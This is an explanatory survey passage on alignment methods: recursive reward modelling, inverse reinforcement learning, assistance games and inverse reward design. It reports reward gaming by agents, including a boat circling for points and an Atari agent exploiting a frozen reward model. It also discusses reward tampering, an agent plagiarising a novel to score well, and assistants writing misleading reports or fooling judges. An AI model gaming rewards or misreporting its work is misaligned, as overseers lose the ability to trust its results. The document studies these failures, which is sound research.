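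Leike and colleagues support their second assumption with an analogy to complexity theory, taken from the 2018 debate paper. Without assistants, the formula is ∃x φ(x), where an agent finds an x and the user checks that it satisfies φ. One example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The search can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this property. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier to the formula, alternating between "there is" and "for all".

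Leike and colleagues add that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests to them that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. However, the mathematical problem has a reliable test, while a user may judge φ wrongly. The formula also describes perfect play, and one participant in the online discussion called the analogy loose because real agents do not find the best move at each step.

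### Judging a whole novel

Leike and colleagues also imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Without help, the user would have to read each attempt in full to give feedback. Assistants could instead summarise the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. These tasks are simpler than writing a novel because each concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. Most educated people could do them. Researchers have since tried to train systems to summarise whole books.

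The assistants' reports have to cover everything that matters about the novel. If they omit an aspect, the agent "might optimize it in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". For example, if no assistant checks whether the story is original, the reward won't penalize copying. The agent could then take the plot of a published novel, change the names, and earn high marks for plot, characters and prose. This would probably be easier than inventing a good plot, and the user might not notice, because a summary wouldn't show that the plot was copied.

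To find such gaps, Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of aspects to evaluate and another point out what the list omits. The user could also judge a list by real-world results. This fix relies on the same method it is meant to improve, so it works only if the second agent thinks of the missing aspect or the user recognises its importance. In the 2019 interview, Leike expected human experts to write the lists at first, which he thought might suffice for three to five levels of recursion. He expected agents to propose the lists only in the very distant future.

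### What the person divides

The lists resemble the subquestions of iterated amplification, but they divide only the evaluation. Leike and colleagues describe amplification by delegation, in which the person divides the task itself, as "imitating expert reasoning". Their example question is how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops and households store them, then combine the answers into an estimate.

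With recursive reward modelling, an agent could estimate the number by any method. It might use shipping records, which the expert had not considered. The user would then judge the estimate and the explanation, perhaps with one assistant checking the records and another looking for pineapples counted twice. The user has to recognise a good estimate without necessarily knowing how to produce one.

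This gives the two methods different limits. Copying an expert with helpers produces answers that they could have reached themselves, although the trained model may reach them faster. An agent trained to earn high evaluations can outperform its evaluators if they can recognise better work. Leike and colleagues therefore think that imitating expert reasoning might not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert is and how much easier the task is to judge than to do. They concede that imitation aims for systems that are easier to interpret and trust. Users of recursive reward modelling can comment on an agent's reasoning as well as its results, but this can be difficult if the reasoning is hard to read.

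### Whether the proposal was new

When the paper appeared in 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, asked online whether it was part of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already written a post proposing to apply reward modelling recursively. Dai said that if the proposals were the same, he would be glad that Christiano's approach would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no independent alternative. The lack of an alternative matters because two versions of the same idea may well fail for the same reason.

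Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. While developing the idea, his team had taken amplification to mean a quite different method, which they came to call imitating expert reasoning. Christiano answered that iterated amplification was a very general framework, covering any combination of a procedure that makes an agent more capable and a procedure that trains an efficient agent from the stronger result. He said recursive reward modelling fitted this framework but, as he understood it, the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. He expected work on each to help with the other.

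When another participant pointed out that DeepMind had cited iterated amplification, Dai said this did not answer his question about what was new. In the paper, Leike and colleagues described their method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. The basic idea was therefore not new, though they claimed to give significantly more detail on the obstacles and possible remedies.

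Part of the disagreement was about what "iterated amplification" means. Leike's 2022 essay says most people use the term for the version based on imitation, which is a different algorithm with different drawbacks. Dai's concern about shared failure still partly holds, because both versions depend on assistants that improve a person's judgement. But only the version based on imitation would fail on a task that is easy to judge but hard to divide. The version based on rewards has its own weakness, which is that it gives an agent a reason to look for mistakes in a reward model.

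### Gaming the reward model

An agent that searches for methods nobody expected can also find ways to earn reward without doing the task. OpenAI trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that gave points for hitting markers along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the markers kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race. In the 2019 interview, Leike compared this with AlphaGo's 37th move. A person would have done neither, so a ban on surprising behaviour would prevent the circling but also the move, which helped AlphaGo win.

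Leike and colleagues call the boat's kind of behaviour reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how the reward is calculated, for example by changing the stored number. Better software security may prevent tampering. A better reward model can in principle prevent gaming, but whether it will in practice is an open question, which they call "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

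*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) shows how an agent can exploit a learned reward model. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The reward models learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips, and some also learned from expert demonstrations. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the true score, which let the researchers study the reward model without human error.

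They then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. As training went on, the reward predicted by the frozen model rose sharply while the true score fell.

Leike described how an agent exploited its reward model in *Hero*, a game where the player earns points for shooting spiders. The agent stood very close to a spider and began to fire, then turned so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave a high reward because the shot seemed about to hit. Since the spider survived, the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

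The proposed remedy is online feedback, which continues during training, as it did for the backflip. Someone who sees the agent repeatedly miss the spider can mark those clips as bad, and the updated reward model stops rewarding the trick. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when they froze the reward model. Even with online feedback, some agents temporarily got worse while their predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors.

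Human judges also introduced problems. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. They meant to help the agent, but this sometimes trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning from human comparisons failed while learning from the program's comparisons succeeded, partly because people penalised the character's death, which did not lower the game's score.

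Online feedback corrects an agent only after it has done something wrong, which is too late if, for example, it has sent an email it shouldn't have. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking users about hypothetical situations, and training other agents to search for loopholes in the reward model. They warn that this search could find more cases than users can review.

In *Hero*, anyone watching can see that the spider is still alive. A user might not be able to spot a comparable trick in a chip design, and would have to rely on an assistant to reveal it. That assistant was also trained against a reward model, and may have learned to write reports that look thorough but miss the fault.

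## Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from fallible behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from what they do, whereas iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling depend on what people say when asked a question or shown a piece of work. For example, someone who lets a crowded bus go by and waits ten minutes for an emptier one reveals something about how they weigh a seat against their time, even if they could not quantify it.

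Leike and colleagues favour asking for feedback, but they concede that people are usually not very aware of all their preferences and may find it easier to communicate them through choices. Watching the passenger also takes none of their time and avoids swaying them with the wording of a question.

A system that only copies behaviour does badly once conditions change. A car that repeated a skilled driver's exact movements would soon crash, because traffic is different on every trip. If it knew how the driver weighs speed against distance from other cars, it could work out what to do in new traffic. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore consider the reward function generally the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task.

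### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, reversing the usual process of learning behaviour from a reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for doing this. In the basic form of the problem, the learner knows what each action leads to and assumes that the person it observes acts optimally.

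Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in situation s and choose as well as possible from then on. If π(s) is the action the person actually takes, a reward function fits the behaviour when

$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a$$

If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides of the condition are zero, so it holds whatever the person does. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting nothing, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Doubling every reward also leaves the best action unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour of this kind how strongly a person wants something.

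Ramachandran and Amir give a less artificial example of this ambiguity, in which an expert keeps returning to one place. From there, chance either brings the expert back to the same place or takes them to one of two others. The expert may value the first place itself or either of the other two.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by using a rule of thumb to choose one of the many reward functions that fit. It favours those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but the person's actual goal may still differ from the one chosen.

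Another remedy is to watch the person in more than one setting. If the bus passenger also waits when the next bus has no free seats, the seat was not the reason. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner free to change what each action leads to needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. But a learner studying one passenger could not change a city's bus routes, and a passenger who makes mistakes would still mislead it.

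### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the perfect expert with a Boltzmann-rational one, who usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one. If R is the reward function, the probability that the person takes action a in situation s is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available and Q is calculated from R. The number α expresses confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At zero the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. With two options and α equal to 1, this is the formula that reward models use for comparisons between clips.

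The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function before it has seen anything. After seeing actions a₁ to aₙ in situations s₁ to sₙ, it applies Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \times P(a_1 \mid s_1, R) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid s_n, R)$$

Suppose a learner considers only two reward functions for a person choosing lunch. In one, a vegetarian café is worth 2 and a doughnut shop 1, and in the other the values are swapped. The learner initially gives each function a probability of 50 per cent. If α is 1, a person who prefers the café goes there 73 per cent of the time, and one who prefers doughnuts goes there 27 per cent of the time. After one visit to the café, the learner's confidence that the person prefers it rises to 73 per cent, and after two to 88 per cent. A visit to the doughnut shop then lowers it back to 73 per cent.

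Allowing for mistakes also makes the zero reward function less of a problem. Someone who cared about nothing would choose at random, and would pick the café ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Someone with a one-point preference for it would do so about 45 times as often. People make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so how often they err also indicates how much they care.

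The learner assigns a probability to each of a range of possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system can maximise its expected reward by acting on the average of these functions, weighted by probability. They tested their method on simulated experts in random environments with 10 to 1,000 situations. It estimated rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better actions. The experts were only mildly imperfect; some, for example, looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

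*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of an expert's choices. It focuses on approximating the probabilities, which can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases.

### When mistakes follow a pattern

The formula treats errors as noise, so under it a person who errs today is no more likely to make the same error tomorrow, but many human errors do repeat. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

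Hyperbolic discounting, a well-known account of temptation, is one such pattern. It multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d). Suppose a person is walking towards a doughnut shop, which offers a reward of 6, and a café one step further on, which offers 10.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnuts feel worth | Café feels worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
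| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

The person sets out for the café and still intends to go there one step before the doughnut shop. At the shop's door, the doughnuts feel worth 6 and the café only 5, so the person goes in. Impatience alone doesn't explain this, because if each step of waiting removed a fixed share of a reward's value, both values would grow by the same proportion as the person approached, and the person's preference would never change.

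A learner that assumes the person is rational, with or without random errors, infers from their eating doughnuts that they prefer doughnuts. More evidence strengthens this mistake. After ten such meals, the lunch learner described above would put the odds at about 22,000 to one in favour of the wrong answer. An assistant acting on this conclusion might start ordering the doughnuts in advance.

A learner with a bias model, an explicit account of how the person's choices depart from what would best serve their goals, can use the walk as well as the meal. Call the value of the doughnuts a and the value of the café b. Since the person headed for the café from three steps away, b/5 must be greater than a/4. Since they gave in at the door, a must be greater than b/2. Together these give

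$$1.25a < b < 2a$$

If the doughnuts are worth 6, the café is worth between 7.5 and 12. The learner infers that the person prefers the café but finds the doughnuts hard to resist at close range, so a helpful assistant would suggest another route. From the last step alone, the learner could have inferred only that b is less than 2a, which is consistent with preferring either one. The bias model therefore helps only if the learner also observes some behaviour that the temptation did not affect.

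The calculation also assumes that the person's earlier plan is what they want and that the choice at the door is a lapse. This is plausible for the smoker who wishes to quit, but the smoker has said so, whereas the learner is supposed to infer what people want without asking them.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues built a learner of this kind and tested it in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. They considered two types of people who are subject to temptation. Alice is "naive", meaning she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. She takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and goes into the doughnut shop instead. Beth is "sophisticated" and predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

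The researchers wrote each type of decision-maker as a short program, and the learner inferred which program most likely produced a person's actions. It estimated the person's preferences together with their beliefs, how strongly they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how random their choices are. Alice's route could be explained only by a great deal of randomness or by a naive planner who values the café slightly more than the doughnuts.

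A false belief could also explain Beth's long way round. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it shut. One walk isn't enough to determine whether this explanation or the one involving doughnuts is right, so the learner assigns a probability to each.

In a third test, the learner saw one person eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the long route. A learner without a model of temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as an accident. The learner with such a model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, because someone who would rather have doughnuts has little reason to walk so far to avoid them.

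Evans and colleagues had no true answer to check this against, so they asked people to interpret the same walks. One group of 120 people knew that the person in the story had accurate information, and the group had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background, and they suggested mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The learner ranked these kinds of explanation similarly, partly because a lapse halfway requires the two values to fall within a narrow range.

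On the three-trip story, 54 per cent of the 50 participants thought the person preferred the café, close to the learner's 59 per cent. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so the true split could be even. Even so, participants clearly did not follow the rule that people most value what they choose most often.

The comparison shows that the learner's inferences about simple, familiar temptations are somewhat like people's. The learner and the people could both be wrong, since observers may share a mistaken theory of why others overeat. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work. They also supplied the list of possible biases themselves. Leike and colleagues note that the problem is impossible to solve without some assumption about how people go wrong.

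### Teaching as well as watching

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two other flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by having the robot aim to satisfy the owner's wants instead. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that people act as though nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare beans are and let the robot try.

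They therefore redefined the problem as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both know the prior over reward functions. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the reward assigned by the person's function. Teaching and asking questions are not written into the rules, but both can be good moves because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both players.

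Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be what a paperclip is worth to the person, and 1 − θ what a staple is worth.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot began with every value of θ equally likely and assumed the person was working alone, it would learn only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ was exactly 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.04 at first but adds 3.2 to the value of what the robot makes.

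Even if a robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one is not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from efficient behaviour to communicate. The human judges in the Atari experiments did something similar when they tried to encourage the agent.

### Two objections from the reward modellers

Leike and colleagues think the game captures a central problem, finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions to a learning system, but leaves out important details.

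One objection is that the robot's performance depends on the prior. A designer who cannot specify the right reward function must instead assign a probability to every reward function a person might have. If the right one is given a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

They also object that a solution to the game specifies what the person should do, and nobody can prescribe how a user behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting. Someone who makes one paperclip and one staple may be deliberately teaching the robot their preferences, or may habitually choose variety. The most efficient solution might be for the person to send the robot the exact value of θ, but anyone who could do that could have written the reward function, and the problem arises because people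 can't.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and questions whether θ exists. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If he was right, no single number captures how a person weighs loyalty against honesty, for example. The learner can be unsure which reward function a person has, but not whether the person has one, because it assigns probabilities only to reward functions. It will therefore always settle on some mixture of them. Irving and Askell had a similar doubt about whether reflective equilibrium is well defined.

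### Helping to build a house

A more practical obstacle is that assistance games are hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational, but experiments still used at most about ten possible goals.

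In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each incorrect change loses one. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to dig out the foundations once the person has marked the outline, but a lot to help with the final decorations.

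A widely used reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which extends the Go program AlphaZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move.

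The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with, so the researchers compared ways of modelling people. A simulated player trained to be approximately Boltzmann-rational predicted real players' actions very badly. It finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25 per cent. Models trained to copy recordings of five people predicted individual actions far better but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a combination of copying and planning, which predicted people well and finished 26 per cent of a house in the same time.

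In simulation, AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent. Real players then built a house alone and with each of several helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human preferences, because a judge can hardly tell whether a single step to the left was helpful.

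The experiment partly answers the objection about prescribing behaviour, because the assistant learned to work with people as they are. But the researchers drew the training and test houses from the same collection, which gave the assistant a good prior. They also gave players a specific house to build so that they could learn how people act when pursuing a known goal. The players therefore knew exactly what they were trying to achieve, unlike a resident who is still deciding what they want from a transit system.

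Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see. A second model, shown the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and little to gain from fooling the user. It could still gain by fooling the judge, so for programming tasks they suggest scoring the code with tests hidden from the user. This works when somebody can write down in advance what the code should do.

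## Inverse reward design, which treats a written objective as evidence

A reward function, like a list of tests, covers only the cases its author thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who is programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and if the robot encounters lava, it may drive into it.

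The robot goes wrong by treating the function as the definition of what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that it should treat the function as evidence of her goals, like her other actions, and interpret it in light of the settings she had in mind. Those settings contained no lava, so a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava.

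People interpret one another's remarks in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Just as the listener considers what else the speaker could have said, the robot has to consider what else Alice could have written, and whether writing that instead would have made any difference to her.

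Engineers have to write reward functions anyway. Unlike the behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning relies on, these functions can describe tasks that no person could perform.

### A model of the designer

In the 2017 paper, a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as each kind of terrain. A path's reward is the weighted total of the features along it. Write W for the function Alice wrote and R for a candidate for the one she intended. Let V(W, R) be the reward, measured by R, that the robot would earn on average in the training setting if it pursued W. The model assumes that Alice is approximately Boltzmann-rational as a designer, so she is more likely to write a function the better the behaviour it produces in training:

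$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta V(W,R)}}{Z(R)}, \qquad Z(R) = \sum_{W'} e^{\beta V(W',R)}$$

The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. The normalising term, Z, adds up the same quantity over every function W′ that she could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each candidate:

$$P(R \mid W) \propto \frac{e^{\beta V(W,R)}}{Z(R)}\,P(R)$$

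Suppose the training garden has two routes, one across four squares of grass and one around them on six squares of dirt. Each square of dirt has a reward of −1 for Alice. She can write a function that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it around, and she chooses the second. The robot assigns equal probability to each square of grass having a reward of −1 or −3 for her, and β is 1.

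| Cost of grass | Value of going across | Value of going round | Chance that Alice sends the robot round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −6 | 12% |
| 3 | −12 | −6 | 99.8% |

The robot's confidence that the penalty for grass is 3 rises from 50 to 89 per cent. Going round is worth −6 whatever the penalty for grass, so V alone could not distinguish the two candidates. They differ only in Z, which takes account of the route that Alice rejected.

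Z also makes the method hard to compute. To find it exactly, the robot would have to plan its behaviour under every function Alice might have written. With 50 weights that could each take ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ functions, and the robot would have to sum over them again for every candidate R.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximated it in two ways. One was to draw a random sample of functions, plan for each, and add up the results. They found that including the candidate R itself in the sum helped.

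The alternative turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in the training setting under Alice's function, then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. The better a designer it assumes she is, the larger β is. The robot then computes Z over the possible paths through the training setting instead of every function she could have written.

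### Averaging, or planning for the worst

The robot cannot learn how Alice feels about lava from either calculation. No training path contained lava, so changing its weight changes neither V nor Z, and the robot's beliefs about that weight stay the same. The robot does learn that it cannot rely on the weight Alice's function gives lava. To avoid lava, it must also plan in a way that accounts for this uncertainty.

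Suppose dirt has a known weight of −1 per step, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +5. It can take a short path with two squares of dirt and two of lava, or a long path with eight squares of dirt.

| Weight on lava | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +5 | +8 | −8 |
| Average | about −5.3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

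A robot that maximises average reward acts as if lava had its mean weight, about −1.7, and crosses it, while one that compares the worst cases goes round it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case by drawing a sample of reward functions from its beliefs and choosing the path that did best under the least favourable of them. Finding the least favourable function separately at every step was substantially more reliable than finding one for the whole path. They suspect this is because a small sample may not contain any single function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one pessimistic function for each kind.

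Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The choice of what counts as zero can reverse a cautious robot's decision, although adding a constant to every score makes no difference to a robot that averages. Suppose the robot in the example measures each path against the short one. The short path then scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while the long path scores +14, −6 or −16. The long path's worst case is now −16, compared with 0 for the short path, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

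A designer can set the zero at the robot's starting position, so that the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting it at the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so that the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. They think this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

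### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of squares where the robot can move in four directions. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square for robots that used inverse reward design and for one that took the written function literally.

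Two versions of the task gave the robot convenient labels for the terrain. In the version about side effects, it could recognise lava, but lava had never appeared in training. The other version imitated reward gaming by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took Alice's function literally and relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot recognised that her function might equally have used the other sensor, and went to a target on which both agreed. Inverse reward design reliably avoided both kinds of failure.

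Real robots rarely have a label for a danger that nobody foresaw, so the harder versions had no label for lava. Instead, each square produced 50 numerical readings whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers turned these values into a reward function either by fitting a formula to the raw readings from 1,000 examples or by training a classifier to sort squares into the three known types.

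The results with the formula were much like those in the simpler versions. The robot avoided lava even though neither it nor the designer had a concept of lava, because many functions that fitted the training maps equally well would have penalised the unfamiliar readings. Every method did worse with the classifier, which had to label each lava square as grass, dirt or target and had a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target.

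These experiments did not use human designers to write the reward functions. In the labelled versions, the researchers drew them at random, and in the harder versions they chose the values themselves. They also selected their planning method by comparing several on the labelled versions, so the results on those versions may be somewhat too favourable.

### The price of caution

A robot that avoids whatever it has never seen also avoids good things, such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the worked example, if lava were really worth +5 a square, the robot would give up 16 points by going around it.

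A robot that plans for the worst case also ignores how likely that case is. Suppose the robot gives a probability p to a weight of −10 and divides the rest equally between 0 and +5. If it averages over the weights, it goes round only when p is above 44 per cent, but if it plans for the worst, it goes round even when p is one in a million, as long as −10 is in its sample. With a large enough sample and a broad enough range of candidates, it would treat almost any new object as dangerous.

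Like assistance games, inverse reward design depends on its prior, so the agent's caution fails if the range of reward functions it considers is too narrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used reward functions that add up weighted features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, there might be no set of weights that rewarded dirt and penalised lava correctly. The researchers also list their model of the designer as a limitation, because it treats her errors as random. Systematic errors are a problem for this method, as they are for inverse reinforcement learning.

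"Inverse Reward Design" predicted that the most useful response to uncertainty would be to ask the designer more questions. A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava could stop at the edge and ask. Later work has mostly tried to get more information from the designer before the robot starts acting.

### A separate reward function for each setting

An engineer usually tests one reward function in several settings and adjusts it until the robot behaves well in all of them. A change that fixes its behaviour in one setting may spoil it in another. For example, if a household robot must keep away from both people and fragile objects, a larger penalty for coming near a vase might push its arm too close to someone's head.

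Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different function for each setting. The functions may contradict one another, because each has to work only where the designer wrote it. The robot treats them all as evidence about a single intended function. If W₁ to Wₙ are the functions for settings 1 to n, then

$$P(R \mid W_1, \dots, W_n) \propto P(R) \times P(W_1 \mid R) \times \dots \times P(W_n \mid R)$$

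where each term comes from the model of the designer described above. Multiplying the terms assumes that, given what the designer wants, a mistake in one setting has no bearing on mistakes in the others. The robot then plans with the average of the candidates, so it has no special caution about new things. The aim here was to make reward functions easier to write.

Unlike the Lavaland experiments, this work involved people. In one study, 30 workers recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid maps, once for each map separately and once for all five together. In another, 60 workers set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The researchers then measured regret, the gap between the reward the robot earned in new settings and the most it could have earned.

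Across the two studies, writing separate functions took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants also found it easier. On the grid maps, their average rating for speed and ease was 5.49 for separate functions and 2.35 for a single one.

Some of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the reward functions people had written for all the settings together. This reduced regret on the grid maps, but separate functions still did significantly better.

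Three further studies, each with 80 people, varied the difficulty. Separate functions again did better on average, taking 25.7 per cent less time and producing 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

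People worked fastest on maps where many different reward functions produced the right path. These maps also gave the robot the least information about the intended function, because a function that worked there could still be far from it.

The researchers showed participants the path that the robot should take, which came from a hidden reward function, and asked them to reproduce that path. This let the researchers measure regret, but participants did not have to decide what they wanted, which is the step where Alice forgets about lava. Ratner and colleagues planned to study designers who work out the desired behaviour for themselves.

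### Asking about options the designer would reject

A finished reward function mainly reveals which behaviour the designer thinks best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what it can leave out, using a program that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a 6-dollar flight, although she would prefer a non-stop one for 7 dollars. She adds a penalty for stops and considers the job done when the program picks the 7-dollar flight, but the next time it buys an overnight flight because she never added a penalty for those.

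Alice's final function shows that the non-stop flight was the best one on offer, but not how she would have ranked the others. Even a human assistant who knew only that she disliked layovers could not tell whether she would pay more to avoid a night flight.

Mindermann and colleagues replace writing a reward function with making a series of small choices. The program might offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. She would choose neither function freely, but picking the one that buys the daytime flight shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The program uses inverse reward design to update its beliefs after each answer.

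Small menus can yield more information in the long run. If Alice picks the best of ten functions, she has only ten possible answers, and asking her again reveals little more. If she compares them two at a time, the program can eventually learn her whole ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million possible rankings. A small menu also makes Z easy to calculate, because the sum covers only the functions on the menu.

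The program chooses questions by how informative their answers are likely to be. A question is useful if the program can't predict the answer but Alice would answer with confidence. If she has no clear preference between the options, her answer is largely noise. Since two complete reward functions may differ in many ways at once, Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets only one or a few.

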